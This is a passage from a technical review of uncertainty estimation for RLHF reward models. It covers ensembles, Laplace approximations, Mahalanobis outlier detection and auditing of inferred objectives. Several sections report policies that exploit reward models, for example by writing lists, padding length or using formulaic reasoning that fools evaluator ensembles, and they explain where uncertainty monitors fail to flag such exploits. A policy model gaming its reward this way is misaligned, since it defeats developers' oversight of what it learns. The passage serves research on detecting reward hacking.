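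Comparing models of different sizes has the same problem. Bou and colleagues read the more negative figure for Llama-3.1-8B as a sign that larger models make the reward more identifiable. But that model has 4,096 features, so its log-variance averages about −0.31 per weight, compared with −0.44 for the smaller model. If both used the same prior, the typical weight is less certain in the larger model.

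#### A measure that cannot fail

Every term that a pair adds to the precision in the update formula is positive, whichever text is labelled as better. Once the optimisation has converged, the variances can therefore only shrink, even if the labels are random. An increase in variance would point to a problem with the optimisation rather than to conflicting data.

Random labels can even shrink the posterior faster, because the factor $P(1-P)$ is largest when $P$ is one half, which is the value a model learns from such labels. The next table shows how different data change the posterior in the two-feature example, using the full Gaussian approximation, which includes the covariance between the weights. The log-determinant of the prior is 0.

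| Data | Log-determinant | Estimated gap on a conflicting pair | Standard deviation of that gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 familiar pairs, correct answer chosen in 88% | −4.7 | −1.6 | 1.9 |
| 100 familiar pairs, labels from coin tosses | −5.5 | 0 | 1.9 |
| 10,000 familiar pairs, correct answer chosen in 88% | −9.3 | −1.6 | 1.9 |
| 100 familiar pairs and 10 conflicting pairs, correct answer chosen in 88 and 9 | −6.6 | +1.5 | 0.75 |

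The 10,000 familiar pairs score best on the log-determinant, but they answer the important question no better than 100 did. Only the ten conflicting pairs help answer it. The determinant multiplies the variances in all directions, so a very small variance in one direction can produce a good score even when the data provide no information about another.

To check whether the objective has been identified, an auditor should look at the decisions that depend on it. This involves finding reward functions that fit the data about equally well, looking for texts on which they disagree, and checking whether the posterior is uncertain about those texts. If the disagreement matters, the auditor can generate pairs that separate the candidates. Skalse and colleagues show that combining two sources of data always leaves less ambiguity than using either alone, provided each contains information the other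 lacks. More data from the same source cannot separate reward functions that would produce the same data from that source.

Bou and colleagues have other evidence for their inferred reward, from tests with inserted markers and from policies trained on it. These experiments can reveal errors in the inferred reward that the log-determinant cannot.

### When none of the candidates is right

A posterior can also concentrate on a wrong objective because the candidates never included the right one, a problem called misspecification. The Alignment Auditor considers only rewards that are linear in frozen features, whereas the toxicity classifier used to train its experts is a separate neural network. Bou and colleagues acknowledge that linear rewards may be too restrictive for complex behaviour and that poor features can hide the structure of a task.

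Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, show that under fairly general conditions, the posterior shrinks to the candidate closest to the truth as the data grow, where closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the data distributions they imply. The posterior becomes approximately Gaussian and keeps narrowing, as it would if the model were correct. *On the Robustness to Misspecification of α-Posteriors and Their Variational Approximations* (2021) extends this kind of result to mean-field Gaussian approximations like the one in the Alignment Auditor.

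Suppose, in the two-feature example, that labellers care only about correctness, so the true weights are (2, 0), but the auditor's features include only length. The data are better than before. The correct answer is longer by 3 in 80% of the pairs and shorter by 3 in the other 20%, and labellers choose it 88% of the time in both groups. The longer answer then wins in

$$0.8 \times 0.88 + 0.2 \times 0.12 = 72.8\%$$

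of all pairs, and the best-fitting weight on length is about 0.33. With 10,000 pairs, its standard deviation is about 0.0075. The true weight on length is zero, more than 40 standard deviations away.

These pairs would have identified the true weights if the auditor had included correctness as a feature. Without that feature, adding more pairs keeps lowering the log-determinant but only makes the auditor more certain of the wrong weight.

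Misspecification also affects the width of the posterior. A 95% credible interval is a range that contains 95% of the posterior probability, and ideally it would contain the best candidate in about 95% of repeated experiments. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that under misspecification the actual percentage can be almost anything. In their example, a statistician estimates an average from measurements and assumes that their standard deviation is 1. If the real standard deviation is 3, the interval is a third as wide as it should be and contains the average in about 49% of experiments. If the measurements vary less than assumed, the interval is too wide.

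Misspecification and non-identifiability can also occur together. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, show that when several wrong candidates are equally close to the truth, the posterior concentrates near that group as a whole. Even a wide posterior may therefore not contain the right answer.

An auditor can sometimes detect a misspecified reward by comparing its predictions with the data in separate groups of pairs. In the length-only example, the fitted reward gives the longer answer a 73% chance of winning in every pair. In the data, the longer answer wins 88% of the time when it is correct and 12% when it is wrong. But to form those two groups, the auditor has to suspect that correctness, the feature missing from the reward, matters.

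## Using uncertainty to flag unfamiliar inputs

An input is out-of-distribution for a reward model if it is unlike the model's training data. In the two-feature example, the pair whose correct answer is the shorter one is a simple instance. The fitted weights give a reward gap of −1.6 with no indication that it is unreliable, while the posterior standard deviation of that gap is 1.9. An auditor who has an uncertainty estimate for every score can set aside the inputs with unreliable scores, without knowing the right answers or what is unusual about the inputs.

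### Unfamiliar prompts and unfamiliar answers

Prompts become unfamiliar to a reward model when users ask about new subjects or write in a new language. Answers become unfamiliar mostly because optimisation leads the policy to produce texts unlike any that the labellers compared. A familiar prompt and a familiar answer can also form an unfamiliar combination, such as a recipe in reply to a legal question.

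LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, tested a DeBERTa-based reward model from OpenAssistant on pairs of English summaries that people had compared. To vary prompts and answers separately, they machine-translated the texts to be summarised, the summaries, or both into French, Spanish and German. They measured accuracy and expected calibration error. To calculate the latter, they sorted predictions into ten groups by the probability the model gave its preferred answer, then averaged the difference between that probability and the actual accuracy across the groups.

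| Text to summarise (prompt) | Summaries (answers) | Accuracy | Calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the summaries lowered accuracy by 6.6 percentage points, compared with 2.0 for translating the prompts. Some of the larger drop may come from the translator, which can remove the differences that made one summary better.

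In a second experiment, LeVine and colleagues inserted, deleted or replaced words in the summaries at random. Under slight garbling, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the reward model became overconfident. Confidence also fell when the garbling was heavy, and calibration became better than on the original text. This is weak evidence that the model can judge such summaries, because neither of two nonsensical summaries is better and a model that scores them about equally is therefore well calibrated. LeVine and colleagues also caution that the labels may no longer hold for such text. Results for the translated summaries resembled those for slightly garbled summaries with about 15% of their words changed.

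Even random prompts had little effect. LeVine and colleagues conclude that reward models are relatively insensitive to unfamiliar prompts. This is a weakness in a model that scores summaries, because nobody can tell whether a summary is accurate without the text it summarises. The reward model must have been scoring the summaries largely without regard to that text.

The study covers one small model and one task, so its figures are a poor guide to current reward models. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reports accuracy for newer ones, built on four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and trained on Anthropic's preference data. The standard versions correctly ranked 70–75% of held-out pairs and 65–77% of pairs in RewardBench, an outside benchmark. The one built on Qwen2.5-7B did better on RewardBench (77.3%) than on either part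 of the held-out data (74.7% and 73.6%). An outside benchmark can be easier or have cleaner labels, so differences in accuracy between datasets are weak evidence about the effect of unfamiliarity. Altering the same pairs, as LeVine and colleagues did, is a better design.

They also tested a detector that needs only the scores. For two answers with rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, the energy score is

$$S = -\log\big(e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}\big),$$

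and a high value marks the pair as unfamiliar. It detected translated summaries with an AUROC of 0.73 and translated prompts with an AUROC of 0.63. At a threshold that classified 95% of one group correctly, it misclassified about 71% of the other in both cases.

Some of this weakness comes from the formula. The energy score is roughly the negative of the higher of the two rewards. Rewards of 3 and 1 give −3.1, while rewards of −1 and −3 give 0.9, although the gap is 2 in both cases. Bradley–Terry training determines only the gaps between rewards, so their overall level is partly arbitrary. High rewards also count as a sign of familiarity, so the score tends to miss unfamiliar answers that the reward model overrates, which are the answers a policy learns to write.

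### Two kinds of uncertainty

A reward model's uncertainty about a pair of answers is aleatoric when the answers are nearly tied and labellers would disagree no matter how much we knew about their tastes. It is epistemic when several reward functions fit the training data but disagree about the pair. Epistemic uncertainty is the kind that points to an unfamiliar input.

To separate them, let $p_\theta$ be the probability that reward function $\theta$ gives to the first answer winning, and let $\bar p$ be its average over the posterior. The entropy

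$$h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

measures uncertainty about the label in bits. It is 1 for a coin toss and 0 for a certain outcome. Before anyone knows which reward function is right, the uncertainty is $h(\bar p)$. If someone revealed the right one, $h(p_\theta)$ would remain, which averages $\mathbb{E}[h(p_\theta)]$. The difference is the amount that the revelation would remove:

$$\underbrace{h(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[h(p_\theta)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(\theta;\,\text{label})}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

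The last term is called the mutual information. It cannot be negative because entropy is concave, so the entropy of an average is at least the average of the entropies. Bou and colleagues use this split in the Alignment Auditor. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, also gives a variance version, $\bar p(1-\bar p) = \mathbb{E}[p_\theta(1-p_\theta)] + \mathrm{Var}(p_\theta)$.

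The table applies the entropy version to some simple cases and to the two-feature example.

| Case | Total (bits) | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two equally likely reward functions give 0.9 and 0.1 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Both give 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both give 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Two-feature example, familiar pair | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| Two-feature example, conflicting pair | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.27 |

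The first two cases have the same average prediction, 0.5, so the predicted probability does not distinguish them. New labels would help only in the first case. In the two-feature example, the epistemic part grows from almost nothing on a familiar pair to about a third of the total on a conflicting one. The last two rows use the full posterior. If the weights are instead assumed to be independent, as in the Alignment Auditor, the epistemic part is 0.01 on the familiar pair and 0.02 on the conflicting one, so the conflicting pair no longer stands out.

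The split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also depends on which reward functions are considered. In the earlier example, where labellers cared about correctness but the auditor's only feature was length, the posterior would have about 0.84 bits of aleatoric uncertainty. Adding correctness as a feature would cut this to 0.53, so the other 0.31 bits were reducible.

Something similar may have happened in the Alignment Auditor's toxicity experiment. The entropy for single texts fell only from about 0.64 to 0.57 over the five rounds, and little of that entropy was epistemic. Bou and colleagues attribute the rest to the intrinsic ambiguity of the texts. But their standard was a toxicity classifier that always gives the same text the same score, so at least part of the remaining uncertainty must come from the limits of a linear reward over fixed features. Better features could reduce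 that part.

### Estimating the epistemic part

#### Ensembles

The most common method is to train several reward models on the same data with different random seeds and treat their disagreement as uncertainty. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes three ways to combine the scores. Suppose three reward models give one answer scores of 2, 2.2 and 5.4, and give another 2.4, 2.5 and 2.6. The means are 3.2 and 2.5, so averaging favours the first answer because of one high score. Taking the lowest score gives 2 and 2.4, which favours the second. The third way subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean. With a multiple of 0.5, this gives about 1.4 and 2.5, which also favours the second. An auditor who only wants to flag inputs can report the spread of the scores without combining them.

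The spread of an ensemble's scores is misleading if its members use different zero points. If one reward model always scores answers 5 points higher than another, the two agree on every comparison, but their scores have a standard deviation of about 3.5 on every answer. *RewardUQ* therefore adds a penalty during training that keeps each member's rewards centred on zero. An auditor can also avoid the problem by measuring how much the members disagree about the difference in score between two answers to the same prompt.

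The members also need different starting points. In the two-feature example, training moves the weights only along (1, 3), so each member keeps its starting value in the direction (3, −1). If the starting weights have a standard deviation of 1, the members' gaps on a conflicting pair have a standard deviation of about 1.9, the same as under the posterior. If the starting weights have a standard deviation of 0.01, the spread is about 0.02 and the ensemble shows almost no uncertainty. Resampling the training pairs would not help, because every pair moves the weights along (1, 3). *RewardUQ* similarly preserves its members' diversity by adding a penalty for moving them away from their random starting points.

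An ensemble of K complete reward models needs about K times as much computation and memory as a single model. To reduce this, some ensembles share one language model and train several small output networks, called heads, on its activations. Others use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a weight matrix and learns a correction to it in the form of a product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 correction has about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) argues that ensembles of these corrections still add memory and computation, and seeks an uncertainty estimate that works with any reward model already trained.

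Saving compute can also make an ensemble less accurate. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) summarises earlier experiments in which adapter ensembles helped best-of-N about as much as full ensembles did, while ensembles that differed only in the last layer helped little.

An auditor needs the training data and the training recipe to build an ensemble. The spread in the members' scores shows how much reward models trained this way can differ, and the deployed model is one of the models this training could produce. The spread cannot reveal an error that all the members share.

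#### Laplace approximations

A Laplace approximation estimates the uncertainty of a single trained reward model by fitting a Gaussian posterior around its weights. Yang and colleagues apply it to LoRA weights in three steps:

1. They train the reward model in the usual way, which gives adapter weights $\hat\theta$.
2. They measure how sharply the fit to the training data, combined with a Gaussian prior, worsens as the weights move away from $\hat\theta$. The inverse of this curvature is the covariance matrix $\Sigma$.
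3. For a new answer, they compute the gradient $g$ of its reward with respect to the adapter weights. The variance of the reward is then

$$\Lambda(x,y) = g^\top \Sigma\, g.$$

The less the training data constrain the weights that an answer's reward depends on, the larger the variance. The method doesn't change the trained model's scores, so an auditor who has the weights and the training data can add it after training.

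Yang and colleagues tested the method on a reward model with 70 million parameters, subtracting a penalty from each reward equal to a multiple of its standard deviation or variance. A policy with 1.4 billion parameters wrote 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. The penalty grew as best-of-N chose from more answers. They interpret this as a sign that the uncertainty rises on unfamiliar text, but the evidence is indirect because nobody labelled the answers as familiar or unfamiliar.

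A simpler version treats only the last layer of weights as uncertain. With activations $z$, the formulas are

$$H = \lambda I + \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,(z_i^+ - z_i^-)(z_i^+ - z_i^-)^\top, \qquad u(x,y) = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z},$$

where $\lambda$ is the precision of the prior, $p_i$ is the predicted probability for training pair $i$, and $u$ is the standard deviation of the reward. The two-feature posterior is this calculation with $\lambda = 1$. For a comparison between two answers, the auditor should replace $z$ with the difference between their activations. Two answers that share an odd feature may each have a very uncertain reward while the gap between them is well determined.

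*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) relates this to a simpler measure, the size of the smallest change in the last layer's weights that would flip the sign of an answer's advantage (its reward minus the average reward for the same prompt). In the two-feature example, this size is 0.63 for a familiar pair and 0.51 for a conflicting one, so the two look almost equally secure. Under the Laplace approximation, the same advantages are 6.5 standard deviations from zero for the familiar pair and 0.8 for the conflicting one. The results differ because the simpler measure treats every direction of change as equally plausible, whereas $H$ reflects which directions the data rule out.

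#### Heads that predict a distribution

A reward model can also output a mean reward and a variance for each answer, and developers train both on the preference pairs. If labellers often disagree about answers of a certain kind, a larger variance fits the labels better because it pulls the predicted probability towards one half. For example, if two answers' means differ by 2, giving each answer a variance of 4 lowers the predicted probability from 0.88 to about 0.73.

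*RewardUQ* explains that this variance mostly captures aleatoric uncertainty, so a high value may only mean that people disagree about familiar answers. On an unfamiliar answer, the predicted variance is an extrapolation, just like the predicted reward, and it need not be large. The mean and variance may also be hard to separate using the data, since a mean gap of about 1 with no variance gives the same 0.73. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes earlier designs that combine such heads with an ensemble, using the heads to estimate aleatoric uncertainty and disagreement among the members to estimate epistemic uncertainty.

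#### Distance from familiar answers

An auditor can measure unfamiliarity directly, by comparing an answer's activations $s$ with those of a reference set. The Mahalanobis distance is

$$D(s) = \sqrt{(s-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu)},$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are now the mean and covariance of the reference set. It measures distance in units of the usual variation. If a feature has a standard deviation of 3 and another has a standard deviation of 1, then moving 3 away from the mean gives a distance of 1 along the first feature and 3 along the second.

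*InfoRM* (2024) and its successor by Miao and colleagues use distances in a reward model designed for the purpose. An encoder turns each answer into a short random code $s$, and a second network $g$ computes the reward from the code. For a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, training maximises the average of

$$\log\sigma\big(g(s_c)-g(s_r)\big) - \beta\sum_{y\in\{y_c,\,y_r\}} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(s\mid y)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big).$$

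The second term penalizes the information that the code keeps, and $\beta$ sets the weight of that penalty. The code should therefore keep mainly what helps to predict preferences. Accuracy on RewardBench was 1.2 to 3.8 percentage points higher than that of standard reward models.

Miao and colleagues use the policy's answers from before reinforcement learning as the reference set. They compute each later answer's squared Mahalanobis distance from this set and compare it with a chi-squared distribution, which squared distances follow if the reference codes are Gaussian. They flag an answer if the probability of a distance at least that large is below 1%. With a two-dimensional code, the cut-off would be a squared distance of about 9.2. They call the share of flagged answers the Mahalanobis outlier probability.

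This share stayed low early in training and then rose sharply. Miao and colleagues had GPT-4 mark answers that exploited the reward model, and those answers lay much further from the reference set than other answers from the same policies. The pattern held for four language models and 15 datasets. In a comparison on one dataset, the Mahalanobis distance separated the exploits clearly, while straight-line distance and the angle between codes did not.

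The reference set is the earlier policy's answers, so the distance measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, not how far it is from the reward model's training data. GPT-4 looked for conspicuous faults, such as excessive caution, repetition and missing the point of the question. An answer with a subtle error would probably have counted as normal, so the results provide little evidence about whether such answers stand out. To make the Gaussian assumption hold better, Miao and colleagues also removed extreme answers from the reference set, which tends to make later answers look more unusual.

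Both papers report that the method does not transfer to standard reward models, whose outliers were often not exploits. An auditor can still use the method without inspecting the internals of the reward model under audit. Miao and colleagues trained policies with a standard reward model, then used the special one to look for outliers among the policies' answers. This requires preference data and the policy's answers from before and after training.

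### Comparing the estimators

| Method | What the auditor needs | Extra cost | What it measures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ensemble of full reward models | Training data and recipe | A training run and a scoring pass for each member | Epistemic uncertainty |
| Ensemble of adapters | Base weights and training data | A smaller training run and a scoring pass for each member | Epistemic uncertainty |
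| Ensemble of heads | Activations and training data | Several small networks on one shared pass | Epistemic uncertainty in the head |
| Laplace approximation on adapters | Weights and training data | A gradient for each answer | Epistemic uncertainty near the trained weights |
| Laplace approximation on the last layer | Activations and training data | A matrix calculation for each answer | Epistemic uncertainty in the last layer |
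| Predicted variance | Ability to retrain the reward model | Very little | Mostly aleatoric uncertainty |
| Mahalanobis distance | Activations and a reference set | A matrix calculation for each answer | Unfamiliarity, without reference to the reward |

*RewardUQ* tests four uncertainty methods under the same conditions: 20 heads on a shared language model, eight LoRA adapters, a Bayesian last layer and Monte Carlo dropout. Monte Carlo dropout scores the answer 20 times with random parts of the activations switched off. The underlying models are from the Qwen3 family, either in their general form or after Skywork trained them as reward models on about 26 million preference pairs. Training uses three preference datasets, and the final test is RewardBench.

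The evaluation gives each reward an interval and counts a prediction as confident if the intervals for the two answers do not overlap. A method scores well if it makes many confident predictions that are correct and few that are wrong. If the evaluation checked only whether the intervals contained the true value, a method could pass by making them so wide that none of its predictions were confident.

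The Bayesian last layer did best in most settings but trailed the ensemble of heads on one of the training datasets. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that keep the language model frozen did much better with Skywork's models than with the general ones. With the general models, they did worse than adapters and dropout, which adjust the language model itself. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which *RewardUQ* attributes to growing overconfidence.

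These results are about confidence on RewardBench, a standard benchmark. RewardBench differs from the training data, but the comparison does not separate familiar pairs from unfamiliar ones, so it does not show which method best detects unfamiliar inputs. The two methods that use a frozen language model can also miss a strange answer if it produces ordinary activations in that model, because the head then receives no unusual input.

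### Testing the Alignment Auditor's flags

Bou and colleagues tested detection using the reward posterior they inferred from a model's behaviour. They inserted irrelevant keywords, called markers, and compared how well different signals separated marked from clean outputs of Llama-3.2-1B. A toxicity classifier's score was close to chance, with an AUROC of about 0.55–0.58. The average reward under the posterior reached 0.63–0.71, and the variance of the reward reached 0.86–0.88.

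Bou and colleagues present this as a way to find inputs where the reward relies on a shortcut. For the inferred reward to learn the marker as a shortcut, the marker would have to predict the preference label in the training data, and they do not describe setting this up. The experiment therefore shows that the variance detects novel text, which is useful, but not that it detects a learned shortcut.

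A learned shortcut would tend to lower the variance. Suppose an auditor starts with the same prior as in the two-feature example. If the marker never appears in training, its weight keeps a standard deviation of 1, and every marked answer gets an extra variance of 1. Now suppose training adds 100 pairs whose answers differ only in the marker, and the marked answer wins 88 of them. The weight becomes about 1.8, with a standard deviation of about 0.3. The marker now raises the reward substantially and adds less than a tenth as much variance as before. Bou and colleagues also predict that a model that has learned a shortcut will be overconfident on such inputs. To test this, an auditor would plant a marker that goes with the winning answers and check whether adding it to new answers raises the reward while the variance stays low.

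It is also unclear what the detector responded to, because Bou and colleagues say in one place that the markers were inserted into prompts and in another that they were inserted into outputs. Their reward depends only on the answer, so a marker in the prompt can raise the variance only by changing the answer, and a strange prompt that gets an ordinary answer will not be flagged. If the markers were in the outputs, detection was easier, because the features average over only about 20 tokens and one odd word can shift them noticeably.

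Bou and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.989 between the variance of the reward and the Mahalanobis distance from the training data, and conclude that the variance reliably flags out-of-distribution inputs. For a linear reward, much of this correlation follows from the formulas. With features $\phi$, posterior covariance $S$, and feature mean $\mu$ and covariance $C$ in the training data,

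$$\mathrm{Var}[R] = \phi^\top S\,\phi, \qquad D^2 = (\phi-\mu)^\top C^{-1}(\phi-\mu).$$

Both the variance and the distance are quadratic in the features, and standardising the features, as Bou and colleagues do, makes $\mu$ zero. Their posterior treats the weights as independent, so the variance is a weighted sum of the squared features. If the weights have similar posterior variances and the distance also ignores correlations between features, the two are nearly proportional. Both would then miss an unusual combination of individually ordinary features, such as the short correct answer in the two-feature example.

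An auditor could check how much the correlation depends on the inferred objective by shuffling the labels and fitting the posterior again. If the correlation stays near 0.989, it reflects the geometry of the features and is not evidence of what the model was trained to do. The Mahalanobis distance would also be a fairer baseline for the marker test than a toxicity classifier, which isn't designed to detect novelty. With a correlation this high, the distance alone would probably detect the markers almost as well as the variance does, without any inference about rewards.

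Flags are less useful when unfamiliar inputs are rare. If the variances of marked and clean outputs followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.87 would mean catching about 62% of the marked outputs while flagging 10% of the clean ones. Bou and colleagues used test sets in which 20%, 30% or 50% of the outputs were marked. If 300 of 1,000 outputs were marked, the detector would give about 186 correct flags and 70 false ones. If only 20 were marked, it would give about 12 correct flags and 98 false ones, so nearly nine in ten flagged outputs would be clean.

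## When a reward model is confident and wrong

Bou and colleagues use high epistemic uncertainty to flag prompts on which an inferred objective can't be trusted. An auditor may be tempted to draw the converse conclusion and trust every score that has no flag. That conclusion depends on four premises:

1. The labels reflect the standard the developers intended.
2. The model class includes a reward function that matches this standard.
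3. The uncertainty estimate is large whenever the score could easily be wrong.
4. New inputs resemble those on which the auditor checked the estimate.

If any of these is false, a reward model can be confident and wrong.

### Labels that teach the wrong standard

In the two-feature example, the uncertainty gave a useful warning about conflicting pairs, in which the shorter answer is correct. Suppose the developers then collect labels on 50 such pairs, but the labellers like long answers and choose the longer, wrong one 80% of the time. The table compares this with the earlier case, in which labellers mostly chose correctly.

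| Training data | Estimated gap on a conflicting pair | Standard deviation | Gap divided by standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 familiar pairs | −1.6 | 1.9 | −0.8 |
| The same, plus 10 conflicting pairs with the correct answer chosen in 9 | +1.5 | 0.75 | 2.0 |
| The same 100, plus 50 conflicting pairs with the correct answer chosen in 10 | −1.4 | 0.35 | −4.0 |

With the 50 new pairs, the reward model still prefers the wrong answer, but its epistemic uncertainty falls from 0.27 bits to about 0.01, the same as on a familiar pair. The developers responded sensibly to the earlier warning by collecting more labels, but those labels removed the warning without correcting the error.

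The posterior correctly predicts that the labellers will choose the short correct answer about 20% of the time, so a calibration check against held-out labels would not detect the error. Only a standard from outside the labels, such as an answer key, would expose it.

The length penalty that Fein and colleagues found in newer reward models may be a real example of an error that an ensemble would miss. If the models learned the penalty because of how developers selected the training data, other reward models trained on the same data would probably have it too, and an ensemble of them would agree.

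### A standard the model cannot express

Good labels do not help if the reward model lacks a necessary feature. In the earlier example, where labellers cared only about correctness and the auditor's only feature was length, training on 10,000 pairs gave length a weight of about 0.33. When the correct answer is shorter by 3, the estimated gap is therefore about −1.0 in favour of the longer, wrong answer, with a standard deviation of only 0.02. Labellers choose the correct answer in 88% of such pairs. These inputs are familiar, since a fifth of the training pairs were of this kind.

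An ensemble would not reveal the problem. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026), a study of learned models of robot dynamics, points out that the spread among ensemble members measures at most uncertainty about the parameters. If the error comes from the form of the model, every member has it.

The Bradley–Terry model also cannot represent some patterns of preference. Suppose labellers prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 70% of the time. The three reward gaps must add up to zero, so the best fit gives all three answers the same reward and predicts 50% for every comparison. More labels narrow the posterior around these equal rewards.

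### Ensemble members that share errors

Disagreement within an ensemble is a sound estimate of uncertainty only if the members make different mistakes. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how different those mistakes are. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five models at each size differed only in the random seed, which determined the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. The team then trained each model as a reward model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size.

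The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out data. At the largest size, their accuracy on summaries of Reddit posts averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when each was used to pick the best of 16 answers, two reward models with different pretraining seeds picked different answers more than half the time. Reward models that shared a pretraining seed scored one another's picks too highly, so models that differ only in their later training still share many errors.

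Eisenstein and colleagues then built ensembles of five reward models and used the average score for best-of-N. A larger reward model preferred the selected summaries to the original policy's 90% of the time when the ensemble members had different pretraining seeds, 87.3% when only their later training differed, and 85.3% when a single reward model was used. The larger model was trained on the same preference data, so it might have shared the smaller models' errors. PaLM 2, a Google language model not trained on those data, also rated the responses chosen by single reward models lowest. Its ratings confirmed the benefit of varying the pretraining seed for summaries, but showed no significant difference between the two kinds of ensemble on requests for help.

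Reward models pretrained from different seeds still shared some errors. After reinforcement learning against an ensemble trained for helpfulness, about half of the policy's answers contained lists, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the training data. The Reddit summaries doubled in length. Policies trained to write factually consistent summaries wrote short ones and left out numbers. Training against individual ensemble members had similar effects.

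The labels did not favour lists, so labellers had not directly taught that shortcut. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training data, where all members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

#### What disagreement leaves out

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show why disagreement misses such errors. They split the error of each of $J$ reward models into a part $c$ that all of them share and a part $u_j$ that is specific to one. If these parts are independent and the specific parts have equal variance,

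$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{error of the average}) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{disagreement}] = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u).$$

Disagreement here is the variance of the members' scores for one answer. The shared error $c$ adds to the error variance of the ensemble's average score but not to the disagreement. If four reward models have a shared variance of 1 and a specific variance of 0.2, their average has an error variance of 1.05 and their disagreement is 0.15. With no shared error and a specific variance of 2, the error variance is 0.5 and the disagreement is 1.5. The second ensemble has ten times the disagreement but less than half the error variance.

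An auditor cannot use the scores alone to measure the error that all members of an ensemble share, and needs evidence from outside the ensemble. If an answer were better by some amount and every member underrated it by that much more, the scores would not change.

In Afrin and Shihab's experiments, four reward models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. If the models' errors have equal variance, their average correlation is about 0.56, and an unlimited number of similar models would be equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones. The estimate is rough because a held-out reward model stood in for true quality. Independent noise in the held-out model is counted as error shared by all four, while any error it shares with them is missed.

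Combining models from different developers may not be enough either. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a policy on school mathematics. Its reward was the average probability that four language models assigned to its answers being correct. The four were the policy itself, which was a Qwen model, and fixed models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. With prolonged training, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, because the policy had learned formulaic reasoning that most of the evaluators scored highly. When the policy was the only evaluator, showing it the true answer during evaluation on 1% of prompts largely prevented accuracy from collapsing.

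An ensemble may be more overconfident when its members share part of a network. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* replaced an ensemble built on one shared network with five separately trained models, and the ratio of error to spread improved by a factor of 2.0. However, the separate models had 3.5 times as many parameters, and a comparison at equal size was too imprecise to confirm the gain.

### Calibration on the wrong inputs

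An uncertainty estimate can pass a test on one set of inputs and fail on another. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) studies how the reward error can grow as a policy moves away from the training data. Let $e$ be the error in the reward and $w$ the number of times more often the policy writes an answer than that answer occurs in the training data. In its simplest form, the argument is

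$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}[e]\big| = \big|\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[w\,e]\big| \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[w^2]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[e^2]}.$$

Suppose the last factor, the typical error on the training data, is 0.5, and the policy learns to write only one kind of answer, which makes up 1% of the training data. Then $w$ is 100 for those answers and 0 for the rest, so the first factor is 10 and the average error can reach 5, which happens if all the training error lies in that 1%. An uncertainty estimate that failed only on those answers would look well calibrated in a test on the training data, but would be wrong about everything this policy writes. If the policy writes answers that never occur in the training data, the bound gives no limit.

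### What to do with a flag

The simplest response to a flag is to withhold the score. In best-of-N, developers can drop the flagged answers and choose among the rest. An auditor who reports accuracy on the unflagged pairs should also report how many pairs were flagged, because withholding most scores can make a reward model look very accurate.

#### Asking a stronger judge

In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a preference model, a kind of reward model that compares two answers directly, on about 6,800 pairs. Its last layer gives an uncertainty estimate that grows with distance from the training data. They sent pairs with high uncertainty to a judge, the large reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. As a control, they instead sent it the same number of randomly chosen pairs. The table shows accuracy on *RM-Bench* in per cent, overall and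 in the hard condition, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.

| Share of pairs sent to the judge | Overall, uncertain pairs sent | Overall, random pairs sent | Hard condition, uncertain pairs sent | Hard condition, random pairs sent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 68.0 | 68.0 | 44.9 | 44.9 |
| 10.7% | 71.6 | 70.0 | 49.2 | 48.0 |
| 26.7% | 76.6 | 73.5 | 56.9 | 54.0 |
| 44.1% | 81.9 | 77.1 | 65.3 | 59.1 |
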